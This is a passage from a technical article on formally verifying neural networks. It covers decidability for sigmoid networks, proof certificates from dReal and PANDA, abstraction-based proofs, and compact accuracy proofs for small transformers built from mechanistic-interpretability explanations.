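One direction is easy. Given an algorithm for formulas with exponentials, a program can rewrite each neuron as in the table above, replacing y = NLReLU(z) with e^y = ReLU(z) + 1, and pass the resulting formula to the algorithm.

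The other direction assumes an algorithm for network queries and uses it to decide arbitrary formulas with exponentials. Those formulas can mix "there exists" and "for all", whereas a query contains only "there exists". Alex Wilkie proved that every such formula has an equivalent with only "there exists", but according to Isac and colleagues, there is no known way to compute it in general. They avoid this problem with a result of Macintyre and Wilkie about the function e^(1/(1+x²)), whose exponent always lies between 0 and 1. When this function replaces e^x, the equivalent formula can be computed, and deciding these formulas is enough to solve Tarski's problem.

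The remaining obstacle is that network formulas cannot multiply variables. Logarithms turn products into sums, and for x between 0 and 1 three neurons are enough to define ln x:

```
x = σ(a)            a   =  ln x − ln(1 − x)
x = tanh(b)         2b  =  ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
c = NLReLU(x)       c   =  ln(1 + x)

                    a − 2b + c  =  ln x
```

The numbers a and b are free inputs of the network, and the property requires σ(a) and tanh(b) to equal x. For x = 1/2, the values are a = 0, 2b ≈ 1.0986 and c ≈ 0.4055, so a − 2b + c ≈ −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.

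With logarithms available, r = p·q can be written as ln p + ln q = ln r for positive numbers, and a few separate cases cover zero and negative numbers. The equations u = ln y and u·(x² + 1) = 1 then define y = e^(1/(1+x²)), which completes the reduction.

### Three sigmoid neurons can square a number

Isac and colleagues wanted a version of the theorem without NLReLU, since few networks use it, and left this for future work. Sigmoid neurons turn out to be enough. Take a network with inputs a and b and outputs x = σ(a), v = σ(b) and w = σ(2a − b), and require 2v = 1 + x. Then w is the square of x:

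```
e^a  =  x / (1 − x)            e^b  =  (1 + x) / (1 − x)

e^(2a − b)  =  x² / ((1 − x)·(1 + x))  =  x² / (1 − x²)

w  =  x²
```

Products can again be computed from squares, using the identity p·q = 2·((p + q)/2)² − p²/2 − q²/2. If p and q lie between 0 and 1, so does every number being squared. Shifting and scaling extend this to any fixed range. A larger number can be written as a ratio of two numbers between −1 and 1, and multiplying out the denominators leaves only products of bounded numbers. The exponent in e^(1/(1+x²)) is also bounded, so the function's value can be computed with one more sigmoid and one more product.

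The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds for networks whose only activation is the sigmoid. It also holds for tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid, and for softmax, which, given two numbers, computes the sigmoid of their difference.

The construction also shows that queries about sigmoid networks can express every polynomial constraint, so they are ∃ℝ-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* lists the same result for several other activations, including the exponential function, ELU, the Gaussian and arctan.

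### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that formulas with exponentials are decidable if Stephen Schanuel's conjecture is true. According to the conjecture, if none of the numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then the list z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ contains at least n numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, individually or together. For the single number 1, the conjecture implies that e is transcendental, meaning that it satisfies no such equation, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873. For the numbers 1 and πi, it implies that no such equation connects e and π. Nobody has proved this, and nobody even knows whether e + π is rational.

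A verifier needs something like Schanuel's conjecture because it must recognise when two quantities are exactly equal. Calculating enough digits will reveal any difference, but no number of matching digits can prove equality. For tanh(1) and 2σ(2) − 1, an algebraic identity proves that they are equal. Schanuel's conjecture rules out equalities that have no algebraic explanation, which an algorithm might never resolve.

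Whether formulas with the exponential function are decidable is an open problem, but formulas with products and the sine function are known to be undecidable. This is because sin(πn) = 0 holds exactly when n is a whole number, and no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers. This argument does not work for the exponential function, because Wilkie's work implies that a formula with exponentials and one free variable describes a finite collection of points and intervals, so it cannot define the set of whole numbers.

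Papers on verification sometimes call a problem undecidable when its decidability is an open question. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) cites undecidability as the reason its solver may never settle a query about networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but it is not known whether the problem is decidable for those activations.

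Even a positive answer to Tarski's problem would not make proofs short, because a decision procedure's running time can grow at any rate. Sigmoid queries can also encode 3SAT, so short certificates for every true property would again imply NP = coNP. For polynomial expressions, known bounds limit how close to zero a nonzero value can be, so a program can calculate how many digits are enough. There is no comparable general bound for nested exponentials, and Schanuel's conjecture would not provide one, because it concerns only exact equality.

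### Networks with one hidden layer

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proved, without assuming any conjecture, that verification is decidable for certain sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Each input lies in an interval, the weights are rational, and the property is a polynomial formula about the outputs. The proof replaces each input x with a variable t = e^(−x). A neuron that computes σ(3x) = 1/(1 + e^(−3x)) then gives 1/(1 + t³), which contains no exponential.

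The method can produce very short proofs. Suppose a network outputs σ(3x) − σ(x) and the property is that the output stays below 1/4:

```
1/(1 + t³) − 1/(1 + t)  =  t·(1 − t) / (1 + t³)

This is below 1/4 exactly when   t³ + (2t − 1)²  >  0
```

Since t is positive, the last inequality is true for every x. The proof fits on one line and uses no digits of e.

Fractional weights become whole exponents if the variable is t = e^(−x/d), where d is a common denominator of the weights. If the weights have two decimal places, d can be 100, and a weight of 1.37 gives t^137. Weights stored as 32-bit numbers can give exponents in the millions, so for most trained networks the method is only a proof that an algorithm exists.

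The theorem also assumes that e^b is rational for every bias b and that a similar condition holds for the ends of the input intervals. No nonzero rational bias meets the first condition, because if e^(p/q) were rational, e^p would be too, which contradicts Hermite's theorem. Ivanov and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a small change to the network's parameters can satisfy it. A bias of 0.1 would have to become something like ln(1.105), about 0.0998, and the proof would then be about a slightly different network.

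The assumption is unnecessary, however. If the biases and the interval ends are all rational, every constant in the formula is a power of E = e^(1/D) for some integer D. Quantifier elimination with E as a parameter reduces the query to the signs of a few polynomials in E with integer coefficients. By Hermite's theorem, such a polynomial is zero at E only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, we can determine its sign by computing enough digits of E. The one-hidden-layer problem is therefore decidable for all rational networks and intervals.

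The substitution fails with a second hidden layer. Computing a neuron in that layer requires e^(−h), where h is the output of an earlier neuron, such as 1/(1 + t³), and no power of t equals e^(−h).

### Proving a bound on one sigmoid

For deeper networks, verifiers rely on fractions that lie slightly above or below the true values. The value σ(1) = e/(1 + e), about 0.7310586, shows how this works. The claim σ(1) < 3/4 is the same as 4e < 3 + 3e, or e < 3. This follows from the series for e:

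```
e  =  1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …
   <  1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …  =  3
```

The claim σ(1) < 0.73106 is much tighter. It is the same as e < 36553/13447, about 2.718301. Adding the series up to 1/n! leaves a remainder of less than 1/(n!·n). With n = 5 the resulting upper bound is 2.718333, which is too large. With n = 6 it is

```
1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120 + 1/720  +  1/4320   =   11743/4320
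```

or about 2.718287. To confirm that this is below 36553/13447, a reader compares 11743 × 13447 = 157,908,121 with 36553 × 4320 = 157,908,960.

The certificate grows as the margin shrinks, although slowly:

| Margin between σ(1) and the claimed bound | Last term needed |
|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 1/6! |
| 10^(−12) | 1/12! |
| 10^(−100) | 1/67! |

Even the last row needs only numbers of about 100 digits. For a single neuron with a known input, sufficient precision therefore takes little computation unless the margin is zero.

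### Lines in place of curves

A verifier has to bound the sigmoid over a whole range of inputs. Between z = 0 and z = 1, two lines enclose it:

```
1/2 + 0.23·z   ≤   σ(z)   ≤   1/2 + z/4
```

The sigmoid curve bends downward on this range, so it stays below the upper line, which is its tangent at 0. For the same reason, the lower line only needs checking at the two ends. At z = 1, the check is σ(1) ≥ 0.73, which is equivalent to e ≥ 73/27, or about 2.704. This holds because the terms of the series for e up to 1/24 already add up to about 2.708.

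Ranges that include both positive and negative numbers are harder because the curve changes from convex to concave at 0. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) shows that checking at most four points is always enough to verify that a line with positive slope bounds a sigmoid, tanh or arctan. The gap between line and curve must be smallest at either an end of the range or one of the at most two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. An exact checker would also have to enclose these equal-slope points in intervals, since they are usually irrational. For a sigmoid and a line with slope 3/16, for example, they are ln 3 and −ln 3.

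The check relies on general facts about the shape of the curve, which need to be proved only once. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) develops the theory of the sigmoid in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Once lines have replaced all the curves, the constraints are linear and Farkas vectors can complete the proof. The cost is an error at every neuron. The two lines above are up to 0.02 apart. Suppose that every neuron has an error of this size and that the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 8. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so errors from one layer can double in the next, and the new layer adds another 0.02:

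| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is nearly useless after five layers. If the weights add up to only 2, the error stays below 0.04 at any depth.

Splitting a range in half reduces the gap between a curve and its chord to about a quarter, but each neuron then has two cases, like a ReLU. The solver in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) therefore adds linear facts about the functions step by step during the search. MetiTarski, an older theorem prover, reduces such problems to polynomial ones and passes them to external programs. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) reported that those programs gave no proofs at the time, so the difficulties with polynomial certificates also arise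 here.

An enclosure that leaves a gap around the activation function cannot prove a property that holds with no margin. For example, σ(x) + σ(−x) is always exactly 1, but linear bounds computed separately for the two neurons also allow slightly larger sums. Substituting t for e^(−x) proves the identity, because σ(x) becomes 1/(1 + t) and σ(−x) becomes t/(1 + t), which add up to 1.

### Allowing an error of δ

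Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed a weaker goal that avoids the problem of exact equality. The user chooses a positive rational number δ, and every variable must have bounds. The procedure then returns one of two answers:

- UNSAT, with its usual meaning for the original query.
- δ-SAT, which means that the query has a solution once every constraint is relaxed by δ.

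An UNSAT answer means the property holds exactly over the real numbers, but a δ-SAT answer may be a false alarm. To prove σ(1) < 0.73106, a solver tests the opposite, σ(1) ≥ 0.73106. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed constraint is σ(1) ≥ 0.73006, which is true, so the solver may return δ-SAT even though the property holds. With δ = 0.000001, the relaxed constraint is σ(1) ≥ 0.731059, which is false, so the solver must return UNSAT. If a property holds with no margin, the solver may return δ-SAT however small δ is.

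Such procedures exist for formulas with exponentials, sines and many other functions. For functions that a computer can approximate quickly, including e^x, the relaxed problem is in NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reports that a robust version of verification is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and GELU. Tolerating a small error therefore makes verification decidable, but it does not guarantee that a safe network has a short proof of safety.

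Ivanov and colleagues point out that verification of sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable in this relaxed sense. Because the sigmoid's slope equals σ·(1 − σ), their tool can replace each neuron with a polynomial differential equation. In their experiments, the solver with the δ guarantee could not handle more than a few dozen variables, so they used Flow*, which offers no such guarantee. On a benchmark in which a network with two layers of 16 neurons drives a car up a hill, they proved that the car reaches the required score for 12 of 13 ranges of starting positions, in 8 to 24 minutes each. In the remaining range, they found a starting position from which the car missed that score.

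### Counterexamples that nobody can write down

In ReLU verification, a counterexample certifies that a property is violated. With exponentials, a solution may have no convenient exact description. The query σ(x) = 3/4 has the single solution x = ln 3, which we can write as a formula. But for more complicated systems of equations, checking that a number described by a formula exists and solves the system can be as hard as the original query.

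*Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem* (Lipparini and Ratschan, 2023) instead certifies that a solution exists somewhere in a small box. In one dimension, a change of sign is enough. For example, σ(1) is below 3/4 because e < 3, and σ(2) is above 3/4 because e² > 3, so σ(x) = 3/4 has a solution between 1 and 2. For several equations, the certificate uses the topological degree, an integer that a program can compute from the values of the functions on the boundary of the box. If the degree is not zero, the box contains a solution.

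The test can miss solutions where a function touches zero without crossing it, as x² does at 0. A tiny change to such a query can remove the solution.

Safety queries are usually easier. If an input violates the property by a strict inequality, so do all allowed inputs sufficiently close to it. When the allowed inputs form an ordinary box, one of these nearby inputs has rational coordinates, and a checker only needs to bound the network's output there.

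### How large the certificates are

dReal, a solver based on δ-decisions, cuts the space of possible values into boxes and discards every box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues extended it in 2014 to write proofs of its UNSAT answers. A proof lists the boxes and records, for each discarded one, a fact about the range of the functions on it. The checker confirms these facts with its own interval arithmetic. If it cannot confirm one, it asks the solver to split the box further.

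Such proofs were needed in practice. Gao and colleagues had found that a standard C library returned a value above 10^53 for the sine of −2.437592 when set to round upward.

They tested the method on 916 inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. dReal returned UNSAT for 107 of them within five minutes each, and the checker confirmed 72 of those answers. These are some of the results:

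| Problem | Functions | Lines in proof | Solving (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | polynomials | 2,145,155 | 1.74 | 203.9 |
| 789 | arctangent, square root | 350,329 | 1.64 | 128.1 |
| 760 | arctangent, square root | 711 | 0.14 | 21.1 |
| 793 | arctangent, square root | 18 | 0.02 | 1.9 |

Each problem has only six variables. Checking took far longer than solving, and a short proof did not guarantee a successful check. One 11-line proof led to 8,191 further subproblems, and the checker never finished.

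Serrano and colleagues applied dReal to two neural networks in 2020. The first, with ReLU and sigmoid neurons, generated images of a road from a car's position and angle. The second, with 64 tanh neurons, estimated the distance to the lane marking from these images. They divided the positions and angles into 400 cells and used dReal to check whether the estimate was within 25 centimetres of the true distance throughout each cell. Each check produced a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers infinitely many images, but only those that the first network can generate.

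Measurements for much larger networks come from cryptography. Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, a system for companies that want to prove a network's robustness without revealing its weights. It first runs CROWN, a widely used verifier that replaces activations with lines and carries the resulting bounds back to the input. PANDA then writes a cryptographic proof that every step was correct, including the four-point checks. These are the average results for image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters:

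| Activation | Proof size (MB) | Writing the proof (s) | Checking (s) | CROWN alone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17 | 226 | 9.6 | 0.44 |
| Sigmoid | 31 | 327 | 14.1 | 0.47 |
| tanh | 32 | 334 | 14.3 | 0.46 |

Replacing ReLU with sigmoid or tanh nearly doubled the size of the proof and made checking about 50 percent slower. At four bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 12 MB, so the sigmoid proof is between two and three times as large as the network. The proof is this small partly because CROWN does not split into cases, so it fails to prove some true properties. The experiments included only robustness claims that CROWN had already proved.

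The proofs also establish less than a proof over the real numbers would. PANDA uses integers of limited length, 14 bits in these tests, and looks up sigmoid values in a table. Zhong and colleagues have no theorem linking this computation to the original network. In their experiments, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved, but its results differed from CROWN's by 2.5 percent for sigmoid and 6.3 percent for tanh, compared with 0.01 percent for the ReLU network of the same size. The tested version also left out the step that hides the weights, which they expect to slow proof generation by a small constant factor.

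## Shorter proofs from abstraction and from explanations of the network

Proof minimization removes unnecessary lemmas but keeps the same overall argument. A different argument can be much shorter if it uses structure in the network that a general-purpose solver ignores. The outputs of some neurons barely change over the allowed inputs, so a proof can replace each output with a range, which is a form of abstraction. Other neurons together perform a calculation that people can recognise, and a proof can then be based on that calculation instead of on individual inputs.

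### A proof about a smaller network

In July 2025, Yizhak Elboher, Omri Isac, Guy Katz, Tobias Ladner and Haoze Wu presented a framework for the first approach in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Its certificates have two parts:

1. A proof that if a certain smaller network has the property, so does the original.
2. A proof that the smaller network has the property.

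A verifier that already produces proofs, such as Marabou, can supply the second part. The first part is new and relies on CORA, a verification toolbox that computes a range for each neuron over the allowed inputs. CORA removes neurons with similar ranges and turns the next layer's bias into an interval that accounts for everything those neurons could have contributed.

Suppose the input of the running example lies between 1/2 and 1. The second neuron, h2 = ReLU(−x), is then always 0, and removing it does not change the output. If x can be anything between −1 and 1, h2 lies between 0 and 1, and the smaller network is y = h1 + c, with c anywhere between 0 and 1. This network can output 2 at x = 1, so it cannot be used to prove property A. The original outputs 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The program must then refine the abstraction by putting neurons back, which here restores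 the original network.

In the paper's own example, the output depends on five hidden neurons. Three of them have the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 0 and 0.09 to 0.11, and their weights into the output are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network is:

```
y  =  −5·h4 + h5 + c        0.18 ≤ h4 ≤ 0.22
                             1.4 ≤ h5 ≤ 2
                           −0.55 ≤ c  ≤ −0.45
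```

The property is that y is never negative. However, the paper's description of the corresponding Marabou query misprints the range of c as −0.05 to 0.45. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2, but the smaller network with the printed range can output only values between 0.65 and 1.15. Interval arithmetic would then appear to prove that y is at least 0.25, whereas the correct range gives only y ≥ −0.25 and leaves the property undecided. The checker for the first part of the certificate would catch this kind of error because it recomputes the range of c from the weights. The example proof later in the paper has the correct range.

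### What the two parts cost

The checker for the first part needs the original network and the smaller one. Computing the ranges, a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, takes roughly one pass through the weights, so this part grows in proportion to the network's size and needs no case splits.

The second part is an ordinary proof tree for a network with fewer neurons. Removing ten neurons that would each have needed a split could make the tree up to 1,024 times smaller. But the easiest neurons to remove are often ones that need no splits. In the paper's example, two of the three removed neurons are always inactive and the third is always active, so removing them shortens the vectors but doesn't reduce the number of leaves. Removing a neuron whose phase is undecided could reduce the number of leaves, but it also widens the interval, which makes the property harder to prove.

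To avoid writing proofs for failed attempts, the program first verifies each smaller network without producing a proof. It generates the certificate only after an UNSAT answer, so it verifies the final network twice.

Elboher and colleagues expect the framework to produce considerably shorter proofs, but they list implementing it and measuring proof sizes as next steps. The published version, an extended abstract (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2026), describes the work as preliminary. They suggest that the checker for the first part could use arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

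Verifiers can also exploit structure by reusing intermediate results from one query in the next. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied this for incomplete verifiers and found that the benefit varies widely and that some networks are very unlikely to benefit at all. Their improved method was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier one. These results concern running time, and faster verification does not necessarily produce shorter certificates.

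### Proving how often a transformer is right

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what calculation a trained network performs by studying its weights and internal values. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starting points. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. Training used fewer than 2.5 percent of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly.

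Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a network gets right. They could not prove that the output is always the largest number, because most of the networks make a few mistakes. A proof with a bound near zero is vacuous.

The attention layer gives each of the four numbers a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Larger numbers get higher scores, whatever the last number in the sequence is. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.236, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by e^1.236, or about 3.4. For the input 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 therefore gets about 53 percent of the weight, and for 40, 40, 40, 50 it gets more than 99.99 percent. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this affects only the roughly 0.01 percent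 of inputs in which all four numbers are that small.

### From millions of inputs to thousands of cases

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The calculation is a complete record of running that program on one network's weights. The theorem is much shorter than even the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the record alone, whose length they estimate in floating-point operations. They also report how the length grows with the size of the problem.

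They tested 102 strategies. In this table, v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is the length of the input (4) and d is the network's internal dimension (32):

| Strategy | Proved accuracy (%) | Operations | Growth | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92 | 2^47 | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3 | 2^25 | v³·k² | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 70.2 | 2^21 | v²·k² + v²·d | 2^13 |
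| Subcubic, without averaging | 34.9 | 2^21 | same | 2^13 |
| Simplified attention scores | 67.5 | 2^22 | v²·k² + v·d² + v²·d | 2^12 |
| Simplified further | 31.6 | 2^21 | v²·k² + v·d + v²·d | 2^12 |

**Brute force** runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the network works. The estimate of 2^47 operations, about 140 trillion, looks high, because a network of this size should need roughly 70,000 operations per input, or about 2^40 for all inputs. Even with this lower count, the cubic proof would be more than 30,000 times shorter.

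**The cubic proof** uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right when the less important positions all contain 5, and also when they all contain 20, it is right when they contain a mixture of the two. Gross and colleagues prove a precise version of this, so the program needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order. This reduces almost 17 million inputs to at most a few hundred thousand cases. However, the bound falls to 95.3 percent because the program counts an input as wrong if any of the related simpler sequences fails.

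**The subcubic proofs** avoid even the list of three-number combinations. They treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and assume the worst member of the group. They also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately. These worst cases may not be able to occur together, as a small example shows:

```
f = y        g = z − y        y from 0 to 10,  z = 0 or 1

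true minimum of f + g                        0
minimum of f  +  minimum of g     0 − 10  = −10
```

The separate minima use different values of y, 0 for f and 10 for g. The averaging step reduces this loss. The average of g over the two values of z is 1/2 − y, and adding it to f gives exactly 1/2. The rest of g is z − 1/2, which is at least −1/2, so the total is 0, the correct answer. In the transformer proofs, this step raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

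The proofs in the last two rows of the table simplify the attention scores. Each pair of numbers has its own score, but these scores are close to a much simpler set in which each number has a fixed score. The proofs use the simpler set and bound the error. At this size they are no shorter than the plain subcubic proof, although they leave fewer numbers unexplained.

Brute force becomes impossible for longer inputs, since networks that find the largest of 20 numbers have about 10^36 possible inputs. The cubic strategy still proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent for these networks, 91.4 percent for ten numbers and 94.1 percent for five, each in under two minutes.

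### Why shorter proofs gave looser bounds

Leaving detail out of a proof saves work, but the proof must then hold even if everything left out takes its worst possible value. For example, the networks have a direct path through which the last number can influence the output without going through attention. This path has almost no effect on the networks' answers, but with a crude bound on it, the proved accuracy was 0.00034 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

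At a fixed proof length, the networks among the 151 that more closely followed the simple scoring rule used to explain them tended to get tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the rule accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness. Across all strategies the relationship reversed, because the proofs that rely most on the explanation also leave out the most detail.

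Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of small unexplained errors the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each close to a simple matrix. Replacing the whole product with a simple table causes a small error. Replacing each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof must cover the case where the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

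The same effect occurs in a simple sum of 10,000 errors, each of size 0.001 and unknown sign. The total can reach 10, although it would typically be about 0.1 if the signs were random. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. For the attention scores, the only known way to show this is to multiply the matrices out, which the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that neural networks often have no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel. One remedy they suggest is to estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the resulting guarantee would no longer be a proof.

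### The arithmetic was not exact

Gross and colleagues did not check these proofs in exact arithmetic. Their theorems are about real numbers, but their programs used floating-point numbers, generally 32-bit. They explain in an appendix that a guarantee for the deployed network would also need a limit ε on the rounding error in the calculated bound b, and a limit ε′ on the difference in accuracy between the ideal network and the rounded one. The guaranteed accuracy would then be b − ε − ε′. They left establishing these limits to future work.

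Rounding probably changes these bounds very little, but nobody has proved this for the 151 networks. Accuracy is a count of correct answers, so a rounding error can change it only where two scores are almost equal. An exact version could treat the weights as fractions, but it would also have to bound the exponentials in softmax above and below by fractions.

### Rival explanations of the same network

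Short proofs can also help to decide between explanations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement and then another is equivalent to a third. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to compute this third rearrangement from the first two. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and use their ReLUs to multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and arrived at a different explanation based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a set of rearrangements can be divided into.

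Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The weights contain small sets of points that each rearrangement merely shuffles. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The hidden neurons correspond to pairs of points, and together they give each candidate answer z a score that depends only on

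```
x⁻¹ · z · y⁻¹
```

where x and y are the two inputs and x⁻¹ undoes x. This expression means "change nothing" exactly when z is the correct answer.

In an ideal network of this kind, each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs produces the same 120 scores in a different order. The gap between the best and second-best scores is therefore the same for every pair, and a proof needs to calculate it only once. The proof then has to show that the trained network's scores differ too little from the ideal ones to close that gap.

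The program that calculates the bound takes the explanation as input but does not rely on it being true. A false explanation can make the bound weak but not incorrect. The explanation therefore plays the same role as a certificate from an untrusted verifier.

The calculation ran three times as fast as brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. The speed-up is modest partly because 14,400 pairs are easy to check directly. Wu and colleagues could not get useful bounds from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that those explanations were incomplete, although someone else might find a better way to use them. For the other 55 percent, the bound alone does not show whether the new explanation is wrong or the method just overestimates the errors. The calculations also do not account for rounding errors.

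Wu and colleagues also describe work by Chun Hei Yip and others on networks that do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Yip's group found that the ReLUs in such a network approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This let them bound the network's error in linear time.

### Larger models

In all these studies, people first had to explain each kind of network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the values in all layers of the first one in terms of a shared list of features. In principle, a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The error of the description obeys this rule:

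```
error after a layer  ≤  K · (error before the layer)  +  new error
```

K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. Errors can therefore multiply from layer to layer, as they can with the lines that enclose a sigmoid. In the study, the bounds were vacuous for whole language models but not for individual layers of ReLU neurons.

Much of the new error arises because features interact. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's sum and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Treating the features separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The proof outline handles this by keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30 percent of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy in its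 descriptions. In one layer, a crosscoder trained this way kept 63 percent of its performance when the researchers removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10 percent for a standard one.

Another option is to fine-tune the network to match its explanation more closely, which leaves smaller errors for a proof to bound. Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Jason Gross proposed this in *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) listed as forthcoming. The proof would apply only to the altered network, so an engineer would have to deploy that version.

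Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how reliable such descriptions are in larger models. They studied small networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model and make its features readable. They used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the part it describes when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they certified that every value differs by less than 1. This is a large error, because synonyms change the model's own values by similar amounts. The certified errors were larger in later layers. The verifier's imprecision cannot be the only cause, because they also found larger actual differences there using attacks. Retraining one stand-in reduced its certified error by about 90 percent.

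A stand-in with a certified error could be the smaller network in the framework by Elboher and colleagues, with the error added as an interval. But these stand-ins have far more features than the model has values at that point, so the network in the proof could become larger. The certificates also cover only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff estimated the possible values at each layer from examples, because current verifiers cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

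### Does a short proof have to be understandable?

Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The forty copies of the running example make this plausible, because noticing that h1 − h2 always equals x replaces about a trillion leaves with forty short steps. In the transformer experiments, brute force needed no explanation of the network, but the short proofs gave useful bounds only when they used what the researchers had learned about attention. The researchers also learned from the proofs that the direct path's effect hardly depends on the last number, since replacing that effect with its average barely changed the bound.

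Requiring a proof also tests an explanation more strictly than judging whether it is plausible. The program never overestimates accuracy, so a convincing but false explanation does not improve the accuracy bound.

But the calculation can still be too long for a person to read. Even the shortest transformer proofs contain about two million operations, and checking that many by hand, at ten seconds each, would take nearly three working years. A person can follow the general theorem and the account of how attention works, but has to leave the rest to a program. This is also true of a long certificate with a short checker, except that here the theorem gives part of the reason the result holds.

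The measure of understanding also has limits. The last column of the table counts the numbers that a proof still has to look up because the explanation does not predict them. This count falls from about a billion to between 4,000 and 16,000, but the whole network has only about 8,300 weights. Much of the remainder comes from the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could not compress. The averaging step doubled the proved accuracy without changing the count, so better mathematics can improve a bound without a better explanation of the network. A correct explanation can also receive a poor bound because small errors accumulate.

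Shortening an argument can make it harder to follow, as when five numbers replaced three readable steps in Marabou's example. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and they call the link between proof length and understanding suggestive.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge compact proofs by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to explain several things at once. They find the method promising because it rewards accuracy and simplicity directly and requires an account of causes. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so this is not an independent assessment. Their main reservation about the field as a whole is that it has no agreed definition of simplicity. An explanation might count as simple because it mentions few things, its text is short, or a short program can generate it.

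Compact proofs use yet another measure, the amount of calculation, which can reverse the ranking. "Run the network on every input" is a very short program, but its record is the longest of all the transformer proofs. A reader can understand that method quickly but learns nothing about the network from it. The cubic proof requires pages of mathematics but far less calculation, and it helps explain why the network works.

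Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that current methods rarely explain different behaviours with the same building blocks. For example, a proof about a network that finds the largest number may not help with a proof about one that sorts a list. They regard informative compact proofs for much larger models as a gold standard, but say that nobody yet knows how to produce them.
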